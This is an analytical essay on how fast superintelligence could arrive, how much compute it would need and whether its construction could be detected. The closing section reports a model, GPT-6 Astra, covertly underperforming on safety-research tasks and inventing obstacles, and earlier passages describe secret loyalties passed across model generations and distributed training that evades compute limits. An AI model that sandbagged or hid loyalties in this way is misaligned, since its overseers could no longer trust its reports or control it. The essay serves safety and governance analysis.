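β stands for intelligence. Luuk sets it at 0.1 for a regular solver and 0.9 for a superintelligent one. If a share r of the available ideas would help, the chance that the next pick is a good one is

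β + (1 − β) × r

When half of the ideas are good, the superintelligent solver picks a good one 95% of the time and the regular solver 55%, so the superintelligent solver is only 1.7 times as fast. When one idea in a hundred is good, the rates are about 90% and 11%, and the superintelligent solver is about 8.3 times as fast. Its advantage can never exceed a factor of 9, which is 0.9 divided by 0.1.

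Some versions also include institutional blocks, where ten of the ideas that unlock the most other ideas need authorisation. This makes testing them take 20 times as long in the digital setting and 5 times as long in the physical one. The table gives the average time to finish over 100 runs.

| Setting | Regular solver | Superintelligent solver | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 times |
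| Digital, with blocks | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 times |
| Physical | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 times |
| Physical, with blocks | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 times |

In the physical setting, the superintelligent solver needs 979 units, about as many as ten consecutive tests. Even a perfect solver, which always picks the best available idea, needs 902. Beyond a certain point, more intelligence saves very little, because few tests are wasted and the useful ones still have to be run.

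In the digital setting, the blocks make the superintelligent solver take almost five times as long, but the regular solver only 1.6 times as long. The regular solver already wastes so much time on bad ideas that waiting for permission adds relatively little. In both settings, the superintelligent solver with blocks still finishes sooner than the regular solver without them, so an institution that delayed only the AI's projects would narrow the AI's lead but not eliminate it.

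Luuk argues that this creates a dilemma for people who expect a superintelligence to transform the world within days. Where most of the necessary knowledge already exists and good ideas are common, the superintelligent solver is only 1.8 times as fast, so intelligence adds little. Where good ideas are rare, intelligence adds a lot, but in physical work each necessary test takes time. Only digital work combines a large advantage with quick tests, and Luuk accepts that very fast progress is possible there.

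The ninefold ceiling deserves little weight because it follows directly from the two values Luuk chose for β. The superintelligent solver is up to 82 times as fast as one that picks almost entirely at random. Nobody knows where human scientists fall on this scale, or whether a single number can describe the difference between them and a superintelligence.

The minimum of about ten tests is more informative, but the total time depends on how long each test takes. If each takes a day, the superintelligent solver finishes in ten days and the regular one in about three months. If each takes a year, they need about ten years and 88 years. The simulation doesn't show which case is more realistic for an industry that a superintelligence would want to transform. Tests in chemistry often take closer to a day, and tests in medicine closer to a year.

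In the model, intelligence also never makes a test quicker, which Luuk calls the model's strongest structural commitment. A very able scientist might find a blood marker that predicts within weeks how a patient will do in three years. Confirming the marker would first take a three-year trial, but later trials could be much shorter. Real experiments can also answer several questions at once, while each test in the simulation returns a single yes or no. Luuk is probably right that physical tests set a minimum time, but a superintelligence would have many ways to lower it.

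### Whether institutions set the pace

The blocks in the simulation stand for the need for human and organisational change, which Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan consider the main limit on AI's effects. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they accept that AI is transformative and that its abilities will keep improving quickly, but argue that this change will set the pace of its effects more than ability will. A hospital that buys an excellent diagnostic system still has to retrain its staff, settle who is liable for mistakes, and persuade doctors to trust it.

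They also see a growing gap between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Running a shop is open-ended, and Andon Labs' experience fits their description. Its co-founder Lukas Petersson told Lichtenberg that agents do best in simple businesses. He thinks an AI could run a vending machine company now, something like Walmart in about two years, and health care in about five. Lichtenberg attributes the differences to regulation and the unpredictability of physical work, not to intelligence. Petersson sells this vision, and his dates look optimistic given that his company's café agent bought eggs it couldn't cook.

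Petersson, who expects automated industry, replies that existing organisations need not change, because new companies with almost no human staff will undercut them. A new firm has nobody to retrain and no old habits to give up. New firms have undercut established ones with earlier technologies, and this considerably weakens the argument that organisations change too slowly. It is a weaker answer to delays caused by regulation. The Stockholm café had to pass a labour inspection like any other, and a company run entirely by robots would still need land, a grid connection and permits.

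Kokotajlo replies that competition would overcome those obstacles. Whoever first built an economy of robots under superintelligent control would gain unheard-of economic and military advantages, so governments would face great pressure to hurry. Luuk, who wants more blocks, also expects commercial pressure to weaken them.

This seems right about rules that a government can waive. Wartime governments converted factories quickly once they felt threatened, and a state that feared a rival's robot economy could approve a power plant in a week. But concrete would still take just as long to set, and the state would still need people to build the first factories. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's argument is therefore strongest for the years before robots can build and repair other robots. After that, the pace would depend much less on how quickly people learn new jobs and much more on whether anyone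 with authority still wanted to slow it.

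## How much computing a superintelligence would take

Controlling hardware is the obvious way to try to slow the arrival of a superintelligence. How well that would work depends on how much computing is needed, because only a few companies and governments could build a superintelligence that takes a giant data centre, while almost anybody who knows the method could build one that takes a dozen chips.

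Researchers usually estimate how much computing a superintelligence would take by starting either from the human brain, the one system known to have general intelligence, or from the largest existing AI models. The two estimates differ by a factor of about a thousand, and a small team's chances of building a superintelligence depend largely on which is closer to the truth.

### The brain as a guide

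The best-known estimate based on the brain is in philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). He consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods, giving most weight to one that counts signals between nerve cells. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ connections, and the average connection passes a signal between once every ten seconds and once a second, for a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal, matching the brain takes 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.

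Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second, about the top speed of one Nvidia H100 chip, is enough to match the human brain. He puts the chance that it takes more than 10²¹, a million times as much, at less than 10%. He also warns that neuroscientists have no consensus on any of this.

These figures are for running a mind that has already learned. Multiplying them by the time a person spends learning gives a rough estimate for training. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, thirty years of learning would take about 10²⁴ FLOP. Carlsmith's plausible range for the brain gives 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP.

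The estimate covers one lifetime and leaves out the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that produced a brain that learns so well. It therefore applies only if researchers already have a learning method as good as the brain's. Carlsmith says the right software may be very hard to create, and he does not try to estimate how hard.

### The largest models as a guide

The other estimate doesn't depend on an undiscovered method. In December 2026, Our World in Data published figures from Epoch AI's database of notable models. The highest is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released that September. When a company publishes no figure, researchers can estimate one from the chips it used and how long they ran, according to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*.

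The real record may be higher, because about half of the notable models, including many of the newest leading ones, have no compute estimate. Epoch AI points out that such estimates also cover only the final training run and omit the experiments that led up to it, which can use a great deal of compute too.

GPT-6 Astra is not a superintelligence, so 9.4 × 10²⁶ is closer to a minimum for the present approach than to an estimate of what a superintelligence would take. Nobody knows whether ten times or a million times as much would be enough, or whether any amount would. The brain figure has a similar weakness, because it describes a system that can learn only as well as one person.

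### What sixteen chips can do

Suppose a small team owns sixteen H100s, few enough that some proposals for registering AI hardware would leave it alone. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so suppose the team gets 40% of their top speed. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, and in that time the chips deliver:

16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 2 × 10²³ FLOP

| Training run | Compute (FLOP) | Time on sixteen H100s |
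|---|---|---|
| Brain estimate, low end | 10²² | 18 days |
| Brain estimate, middle | 10²⁴ | 5 years |
| Brain estimate, high end | 10²⁶ | 500 years |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.4 × 10²⁶ | 4,650 years |

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that training DeepSeek's V3 model, from late 2024, took 2.788 million hours of chip time, about a tenth of what Meta used for a comparable model. Some people doubt DeepSeek's number. Even if it is right, sixteen such chips would need about twenty years to train it.

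A team would be unwise to start a five-year training run, because methods improve in the meantime. If the compute needed for a given result falls by two-thirds each year, the team could wait about a year and a half, train for eleven months, and finish in half the time. Epoch AI uses a similar trade-off to estimate how long a training run should last.

A team with some money could also rent more chips for a shorter time. Training a small model called nanochat recently cost $73 for three hours on eight H100s, or about $3 per chip per hour. At that price, 10²⁴ FLOP costs roughly $2 million, and a thousand rented chips could do it within a month. A run the size of GPT-6 Astra's would cost about $2 billion. Thousands of firms could afford to use the method if the middle brain estimate is right and somebody finds it, but very few could afford the present approach if that is the only one that works.

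### Training one mind is only the start

A team that trained such a system would still have to run it. If thinking at human speed takes 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, sixteen H100s at 40% utilization could run about six copies. Six capable assistants working around the clock would be worth a lot of money, but they would not be a superintelligence.

Genewein and colleagues set a threshold for superintelligence equivalent to doing 100,000 years of expert work in about one year. If each copy of an AI is only as good as a human expert and works at human speed, this takes 100,000 copies, which need about 250,000 H100s. The largest known AI data centre has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI (updated November 2026). A large company could therefore run a superintelligence made of human-level copies, but a small team in a basement could not.

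The team's system would have to think much better than people do, or each copy would have to run on far less hardware than Carlsmith's middle estimate. The team could also use its first six copies to earn money and rent more chips, but the project would then have customers and bills, and would grow only as fast as a business does.

### What one gaming card assumes

Byrnes thinks a single gaming card could train a human-level system, but he expects real teams to use about ten data-centre chips for a couple of weeks. At 40% utilisation, ten H100s deliver about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP in two weeks, about 1/200 of the middle estimate for the brain. In *Foom & Doom 1* he estimates that training would take a thousandth of the computing developers were using to train language models in 2022. He says this guess is based largely on his opinions about which calculations the brain performs.

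Getting from 10²⁴ down to 5 × 10²¹ takes several assumptions. A fast gaming card performs about 10¹⁴ operations a second, so the brain's useful work must take no more than a tenth of Carlsmith's middle figure. This is easy to accept, since it is well within his range. The system would also have to learn in about a year and a half of experience what a person learns in thirty years. If the brain needs only 10¹³ operations a second, 5 × 10²¹ operations would cover about fifteen years of experience, which is a much less demanding assumption.

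Memory may be a bigger obstacle than speed. A gaming card holds a few tens of gigabytes. Carlsmith mentions a brain simulation by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich that would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the strength of every connection. Izhikevich didn't have that much memory, so his program rebuilt the simulated brain's anatomy at every step. Byrnes's figure is right only if a mind can do without nearly all of this detail. That may be true, because a simulation of the brain's wiring copies many things thinking might not need, but nobody has demonstrated it.

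The method also has to suit the hardware. Graphics cards are fast when they do the same arithmetic on long rows of numbers, but signals in the brain are scattered and irregular, so a program that copied this pattern too closely might use only a small part of the card's speed. None of these assumptions is absurd, but Byrnes's conclusion depends on all of them being true and on somebody finding the method.

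### How fast the requirement falls

A team that relies on the present approach may need less compute as methods improve. Algorithmic efficiency refers to how much compute it takes to reach a fixed level of ability. If that amount falls by a factor of r each year, a team that needs G times as much compute as it has will have enough in log G / log r years. Sixteen H100s would need 4,650 years for a run like GPT-6 Astra's, so G is 4,650 if the team wants the run to take one year.

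Anson Ho reviewed the estimates of r for Epoch AI. A 2024 study found a factor of 3 a year, and a 2025 study found 6. Ho's own guess, which also covers the tuning done after the initial training on text prediction, is 10, with an 80% chance that the true value is between 2 and 50.

| Improvement per year | Years until sixteen H100s could do the run in a year |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 12.2 |
| 3 times | 7.7 |
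| 6 times | 4.7 |
| 10 times | 3.7 |
| 50 times | 2.2 |

Cheaper chips would also close the gap sooner. Genewein and colleagues estimate that compute per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5 a year. If a team kept replacing its hardware on a fixed budget while efficiency tripled each year, the gap would close in 5.6 years instead of 7.7.

Estimates of r are very uncertain because there is so little data. A common method is to find models of equal ability and measure how the compute used to train them falls over time, but few models have both a reliable compute figure and comparable test scores. Ho gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well, and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to about 240 million times in a year, which shows how badly this method can go wrong.

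Nanochat is a more concrete case. It matches GPT-2, a language model OpenAI trained in 2019 for about $43,000, at roughly a 600th of the cost. Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), suggests that the factor of 600 might consist of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning methods, 2.5 from using the chips more efficiently and 8 from better training text. Excluding cheaper hardware, the improvement is a factor of 100 in seven years, or about 1.9 times a year. At that rate, the team would wait nearly 13 years.

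Byrnes also argues that improvements to the core learning method since 2018 add up to less than tenfold, or about 30% a year, excluding the Transformer (the network design behind today's language models). Such improvements alone would take 32 years to bring GPT-6 Astra within the team's reach. His pessimism about language models therefore makes the small-team scenario depend even more on the new method.

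### Improvements that pay off at scale

Dividing a large computing estimate by three each year also assumes that better methods help small projects as much as large ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that they probably don't.

Researchers tried to explain an earlier estimate that language models had become 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern model, replaced its components with older versions, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same accuracy. Together, the improvements they tested made the model only about 8 times as efficient. Including published estimates for changes they couldn't test brought the total to about 76 times, which still left most of the estimated gain unexplained.

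Researchers found much of the missing progress when they varied the size of the models. Before the Transformer, developers used networks called LSTMs. The Transformer needed about 8 times less compute than an LSTM to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times less to reach a higher level. If this trend continues up to the large training runs of 2023, the advantage grows to 352 times. A better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it reads contributes another factor of 3.7, and everything else contributes about 2.6. Multiplied together, these gains come to roughly 3,360, mostly from the switch to the Transformer and the better balance between model size and text.

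The result is suggestive but depends on a very long extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues used at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP for any model, and less for the LSTMs, but they draw conclusions about runs that used more than 10²² FLOP. Ho also doubts that scale explains everything, because models improved during a year in which training compute hardly grew. He thinks better data played a large part.

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, some of the progress people attribute to new ideas came from companies spending more on old ones. Someone who had kept using 10¹⁶ FLOP would have seen methods improve only about 20-fold, less than hardware improved over a similar period.

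A team with sixteen H100s could use 2 × 10²³ FLOP a year, about fifteen times the compute of the 2023 runs in the extrapolation, so it could benefit from nearly everything developers had found by 2023. Later discoveries may help it less. If the next big improvement helps greatly at 10²⁷ FLOP but hardly at all at 10²³, the companies' models will improve much more than the team's, and the estimate of 7.7 years will be too low.

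### Catching up with a moving target

Even if the gap closed on schedule, the team would only have matched a model from 2026. Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, and better methods help the companies too. If two more years of such growth gave a company a superintelligence, its training run would use 25 times as much compute as GPT-6 Astra's. With efficiency tripling each year, the sixteen-chip team would follow more than ten years later.

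Some ways of saving compute are available only to developers who follow others. In distillation, a small model learns from the output of a larger one, called its teacher. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities and took 3% of the compute. The usual figures leave out the compute used to train the teacher, so they overstate the method's efficiency. A small team can use distillation to approach an existing model's level, but it needs something more to surpass it.

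The most realistic way for a few people to get a nearly leading system onto their own machines is to download a model that a large developer has released, which lets them skip most of the training. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the best such model was six to seven months behind the closed ones in cybersecurity. The companies with closed models would still have had the same ability half a year earlier, and would have far more chips to run their models.

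### Cheap ideas and expensive tests

The case for a small team looks stronger if its job is to find a new idea. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute behind the paper that introduced each one. About half of them would still have been possible under a limit of eight H100 GPUs.

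The Transformer is one of the 36 innovations on the list. Its inventors trained all their models on one machine with eight chips of an older type, using about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total. Sixteen H100s could repeat every experiment in their paper in under two hours. A quarter of the innovations took almost no calculation to develop because they were more efficient ways of doing the same arithmetic. Testing some of these still required many chips at once.

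Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments, which don't usually appear in papers, and later tests on larger models. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic also keep their best ideas secret, so the list may miss innovations that took much more compute. The amount of hardware used to develop an innovation has grown about 2.1-fold a year, and if that continues, the typical innovation in 2028 will take around a thousand H100s. Part of this growth may only reflect researchers using whatever hardware they have, since Barnett measured how much they used, not the minimum they needed.

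The two sets of findings are more compatible than they seem. A few people can invent something like the Transformer on one machine, but its full value appears only when someone spends heavily to scale it up. Many other ideas look just as promising in small tests and then fail in large ones. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, concludes that researchers need much more compute to find out which ideas work at scale, and to improve the best systems, than to come up with the ideas. A small team with ten good ideas may therefore be unable to tell which one will work at scale.

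Byrnes's brain-like method would be an exception, because if he is right, it would reach its full power on cheap hardware and the team would see the result for itself. The history of language models contains no clear example of such an improvement, but this is only modest evidence against him, since he expects the new method to be entirely different from language models.

### The Riemann hypothesis

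All the estimates based on trends assume that language models can eventually become superintelligent. Byrnes thinks they can't, because imitating human text naturally limits them to existing human knowledge. In 2025 he gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that can stay unsolved for a long time and still have an elegant solution, and it has since become a test of his view.

In November 2026, Anthropic's model Claude led the proof of the hypothesis, working with a mathematician at the company. No human text contained the proof, so such a model is not strictly limited to existing knowledge.

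Claude is no longer a pure imitator, because developers also train their models by rewarding them for solving problems. Byrnes could make this point in reply, but companies build models this way, so the ceiling matters only if it applies to such models.

It is harder to say how far beyond human knowledge such models can go. In mathematics, a computer can reject every false step, so a model can try a vast number of ideas without building on errors, but most subjects have no such check. People had also posed the problem and studied it for over 160 years. A single proof cannot refute Byrnes's prediction that language models would be unable to keep building new ideas on new ideas for centuries.

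Outside mathematics, a shortage of practice material may slow the present approach more than any hard limit does. Critics argue that today's methods would need records of millions of attempts at every job, which could take years or decades to collect. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that this lack of data would slow rapid progress but probably not stop it.

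Byrnes was still right that a solvable problem can go unsolved for a very long time, even with a large prize for solving it. But one of the most capable language models solved this one, and only a few rich companies can build such models. A large company therefore seems the most likely to find the missing learning method too.

Such a company could also use the method immediately. By the brain estimate, thirty years of learning takes 10²⁴ operations, which the largest known data centre could carry out in about half an hour at 40% utilisation.

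## Whether anyone would notice it being built

A training run that lasts half an hour gives outsiders almost no time to react, even if they know where the data centre is. Most projects would take much longer, so a government, a rival or the public might notice something before the work was finished.

A superintelligence could go unnoticed because its builders hid the hardware, because a few people inside a well-known company kept it secret, or because the builders did not realise what they had made. Each case calls for different detection methods. Satellites can find a large data centre but can't show what its computers are doing, and even an honest company can't report an ability it has overlooked.

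### What gives a large project away

Electricity use is probably the hardest thing to hide. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts, roughly as much as 110,000 American homes. A site that size needs large transmission lines and its own substation. Nearly all the power turns into heat, so the site also needs rows of cooling equipment, which satellites can photograph.

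The chips can also be traced, because only a few companies make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners. They expect researchers could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That is four times the 250,000 H100s that a superintelligence made of human-level copies would need. But those chips probably have many different owners, and anyone who gathered a quarter of them in one place would again need a site that satellites can see. Electricians, suppliers and researchers would also know about the site, and any of them might reveal it.

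These signs fade quickly as a project gets smaller:

| Chips (H100s or equivalent) | Power | What an outsider could see |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130 MW | Substations, transmission lines and a lot of heat |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Very large cooling equipment on a fairly small building |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling units like those of a hospital or supermarket |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

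Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably detect data centres with as few as about 10,000 chips. That figure rests on a single study, in which a program searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Intelligence agencies may do better, since they can combine images with informants and sales records. But a determined state may also be good at hiding data centres, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out concealed sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

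### A limit of sixteen chips

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, published a draft treaty that would stop everyone from building a superintelligence until it could be done safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would have to register every set of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s and keep it in a monitored facility. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴.

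The limit is a compromise between safety and what inspectors can manage. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hobbyists would not exceed it by accident. According to the draft, sixteen chips would take a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. The previous section's estimate of five years assumed more precise arithmetic, which the chips do at half the speed, and slightly lower utilisation. A lower limit would be even harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues would start monitoring clusters above 10,000 chips on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day and those above 100 by the hundredth, but they allow two years to find the rest.

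Monitoring the electricity grid may reveal a cluster of sixteen chips, which is too small for satellites to find. Parshall (2026) calculates in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* that sixteen H100s and their cooling draw about 26 kilowatts, as much as roughly 20 American households. That would be conspicuous in a home. Many businesses use as much, but most of them close at night, while a training run continues around the clock. Among 796 measured buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts, only six had demand as steady as a training run's.

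Utilities have found hidden equipment of this size before. In the early 2010s, illegal cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year. Parshall estimates there were about 4,000 sites at the peak, each using 20 to 40 kilowatts. The utility compared the power entering each part of the grid with the power recorded by customers' meters, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%. This comparison would miss chip owners who pay their bills, but their meters would show unusually steady demand.

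The small team Byrnes imagines would not have to hide. Ten H100s are under the treaty's limit, and his two-week run of about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP is half the amount at which monitoring begins. If one gaming card is enough, the computer would draw less power than a kettle. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would not withstand a new method that needs so little hardware, which is one reason the draft also restricts research.

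### One training run on many small sites

The draft treaty had a weakness even against methods that need a lot of hardware. In distributed training, each site trains its own copy of a model for a while, and the sites then use ordinary internet connections to combine what their copies have learned. Every site could stay under the limit while the whole project broke the rules. The draft forbade this, but an inspector who found one site might be unable to prove that it was part of a larger project.

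Robi Rahman of MIRI built a simulator to find out how serious the problem is. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) describes how the simulator multiplies a project's total computing by an efficiency factor to get the size of the single-site run that would do the same work. The factor accounts for several losses. Copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, compressing the messages makes them less accurate, and averaging many copies gives a worse result than training one. If these effects left 95%, 99% and 60% of the value, the efficiency would be the product of the three, or 56%. The number of copies usually matters most.

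Rahman used the simulator to estimate what it would cost to pass three legal thresholds with sites that all stay under the sixteen-chip limit and have slow connections:

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Sites | Efficiency | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty | 10²⁴ | 2 | 80% | $1.6 million |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | 34 | 37% | $31 million |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | 4,706 | 39% | $3.8 billion |

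The smallest projects that break the treaty's ban would therefore be cheap. The larger ones cost far more and produce worse models than one would expect from the table, because each site has too little memory for a model of the ideal size. After correcting for this, Rahman finds that the 10²⁶ run would produce a model only as good as one from a well-designed run of about 2 × 10²⁵.

The bigger numbers are very uncertain because the largest real run of this kind used only 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, and the simulator's main losses come from experiments with at most 16 copies. Parshall, who adjusted the simulator and assumed faster connections, gets about 300 sites for the 10²⁶ run instead of 4,706. At Rahman's cost per site, those would cost roughly $240 million.

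The original limit covered only how fast the chips calculate. Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so an unregistered site could hold a model of about 240 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Rahman proposed also limiting each unregistered site to 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, the amount in sixteen H100s. The largest model that fit would then have about 91 billion parameters. An evader would need about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality, and a 10²⁵ run would cost about 50% more. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) announced the change a month before the paper appeared and said that it nearly doubles the cost of training leading models.

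The extra sites matter more than the extra cost, because inspectors only have to find one. Power data alone will not reveal a cluster that shares a meter with a much larger user, so Parshall also calculates how many random visits it would take to find one. About 235,000 American sites use enough electricity to mask sixteen chips. If k of them contain a cluster and inspectors visit a random share f, the chance of finding at least one is about

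1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

The next table gives the number of visits needed for a 95% chance of detection within two years, assuming every cluster stays within the memory limit and inspectors always recognise what they see.

| Size of the run (FLOP) | Clusters of sixteen chips | Inspections a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 15 | 21,209 |
| 10²⁶ | 298 | 1,172 |
| 10²⁷ | 33,838 | 10 |

Ten random inspections a year would probably expose a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, about the size of GPT-6 Astra's, because it would need over half a million chips spread across many sites. A small team with a single cluster in one room would be much harder to find. To have a 95% chance of finding it, inspectors would have to visit 95% of the sites, or about 112,000 a year, compared with the roughly 30,000 inspections the US workplace safety agency carries out each year.

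More sites also mean more people who could report the project. Suppose everyone who knows about it has a 1% chance of doing so. With 10 people, the chance that somebody reports it is about 10%, and with 300 it is 95%. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists six largely independent ways to check compliance, three of which rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and intelligence work. Governments could use these three almost immediately, whereas the technical methods still need a lot of development. How well these three work depends on how many accomplices the project has and how loyal those people are.

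MIRI concludes that an evader would be highly unlikely to keep such an operation secret, given a register of chips, rewards for whistleblowers and inspections at short notice. Rahman, however, rates whistleblower programmes as highly effective against private groups but not against states. This seems right, because a state can watch and punish its own technicians. A company or criminal group that tried to hide thousands of chips would probably fail, but a large country might succeed for years.

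### A few people inside a large company

The companies most likely to build a superintelligence don't need to hide their data centres. People already know they train AI models, so a secret project could use the same buildings and chips as their public projects, and only a few insiders would know what the newest system could do.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, expects a superintelligence to be built in secret. Its *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* offers a guess that companies usually announce a new ability three to nine months after first having it. That gap could grow once a system matches the best humans at every mental task, because the company's leaders would fear a public backlash, faster rivals and a government order to stop. The system could also do their research, so fewer people would have to know about it. Companies already normally use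 models internally before release, as the July 2026 incident showed.

The main objection to such secrecy is that too few people would check the system. AI Futures Project expects that a few dozen people would judge whether it is trustworthy, and an equally small group of executives and officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. During the Manhattan Project, some physicists worried that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere, and did calculations before deciding it was safe. The author expects equally serious arguments about AI, but with more speculation and fewer calculations, because no established theory predicts what goals a trained network will have.

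Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) focuses more on the risk that insiders might misuse a system that works perfectly. Even dictators have depended on soldiers, officials and workers who could refuse to cooperate. If AI systems can do all these jobs, a leader needs far fewer people. An executive could claim exclusive access to the newest system on security grounds, then use it to design weapons, plan strategy or break into military computers.

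The report also describes how an executive could build secret loyalties into AI systems. He tells an obedient AI workforce to make the next generation of models loyal to him while they appear to serve everyone. That generation designs the next in the same way, until armies and governments are using models that are loyal to him. Forethought points out that researchers have already trained models to hide an aim until they can act on it, although doing this across several generations in systems that outsiders test would be much harder.

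AI workers would also make secrets easier to keep. A project normally needs more people as it grows. If each insider has a 1% chance of speaking out, the chance that at least one does is about 30% with three dozen insiders and nearly 100% with a thousand. A company that replaced those thousand people with instances of a model could expand the project while reducing the number of insiders.

A secret project of this kind would still be noticeable inside the company. Running 250,000 H100s for an unnamed purpose would take chips away from paying customers and other research teams, and those teams would complain. But they might learn only that an important project existed, which is common in companies that train AI models.

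### What openness would cost

Those who favour secrecy argue that an announcement would make rivals work faster and give thieves a target. In the AI Futures Project essay, the writer says he used to believe that openness would cause a race, which somebody would win by neglecting safety. He now thinks that rivals are already racing about as hard as they can, and he expects China's government to find out about a secret project. The Manhattan Project stayed hidden from the US Congress, which was supposed to supervise it, but not from the Soviet Union.

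That reply is convincing about effort but less so about ideas. A rival that already spends all it can may be spending it on the wrong approach, and news that another approach has worked would save it years of failed experiments. If the method is as cheap as Byrnes expects, even a hint could be enough. The danger seems smaller for language models, because several companies already use similar methods and mostly lack chips rather than information.

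The risk of theft depends on what a company reveals. AI Futures Project wants companies to keep the file that contains the model private, but it wants the public to know what the latest systems can do and at least ten thousand outside researchers to be able to test them under close monitoring. A published test score gives a thief nothing to copy. Giving ten thousand people access is riskier because someone could train an imitation on the model's answers, though the company could limit the number of questions and watch for suspicious patterns.

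A company could announce an ability without publishing the method or the model. It would give up some of the lead that secrecy protects, but far more people could look for faults before it relied on the system.

### Builders who do not know what they have

Neither openness nor inspection helps if the builders themselves are mistaken about what they have built. Developers choose how to train a model and find out afterwards what it can do, so they might make a superintelligence by accident, although some people find this absurd because today's models take months of work and huge sums of money. Scher and colleagues argue for stopping early partly because nobody can reliably predict when dangerous abilities will appear.

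A superintelligence could go unnoticed if its abilities jumped suddenly during training. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes the task 0.6% of the time. At 99% per step it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9%, 90% of the time. The developers would see a small, steady improvement in each step, while the model went from almost always failing at long projects to usually completing them. If they tested it only every few weeks, they could miss the change, and the brain-like system that Byrnes expects might go from unimpressive to superhuman between two tests.

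A finished model could also have abilities its developers never brought out. DeepSeek's V4 Pro did much better on Humanity's Last Exam once it could use tools. Scher and colleagues warn that a new way of prompting an old model could make it perform much better. A company might therefore test a model, correctly report a modest result, and release it, only for the model to become far more capable when a customer writes a better scaffold.

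The third possibility is a collective that nobody assembled on purpose. Each developer tests its own agents, but no one tests the network that agents from different developers form when they trade and divide up work. The message board of July 2026 was a small example. A much larger network of agents from hundreds of companies might become superintelligent without any one company building it, and no developer would be responsible for noticing.

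### How tests can mislead

*Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, distinguishes three chances developers have to discover what a model is really like: auditing it before release, monitoring it while it works, and investigating after something has gone wrong. All three become harder if the model behaves differently when it detects signs of being checked, or does poor work without reporting it.

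*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reports that OpenAI staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles. The company then gave the model matched coding tasks, presenting them either as safety research or as research into making AI more capable. GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the capability version. The older GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no difference.

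The poor results were correlated with the model's ethical doubts. Many of the tasks were unpleasant, such as teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI says openly refusing many of them would arguably have been right. GPT-6 Astra instead did worse work without saying so, and the company's monitors mostly missed it. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, for reasons OpenAI has not fully identified.

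This shows that a low score can reflect what a model is willing to do as well as what it can do, though it is far from a superintelligence pretending to be stupid. The comparison revealed this only because GPT-6 Astra tried harder in one version than in the other. If a model held back equally in both, the scores would match and the developers would mistake the low result for its true ability.

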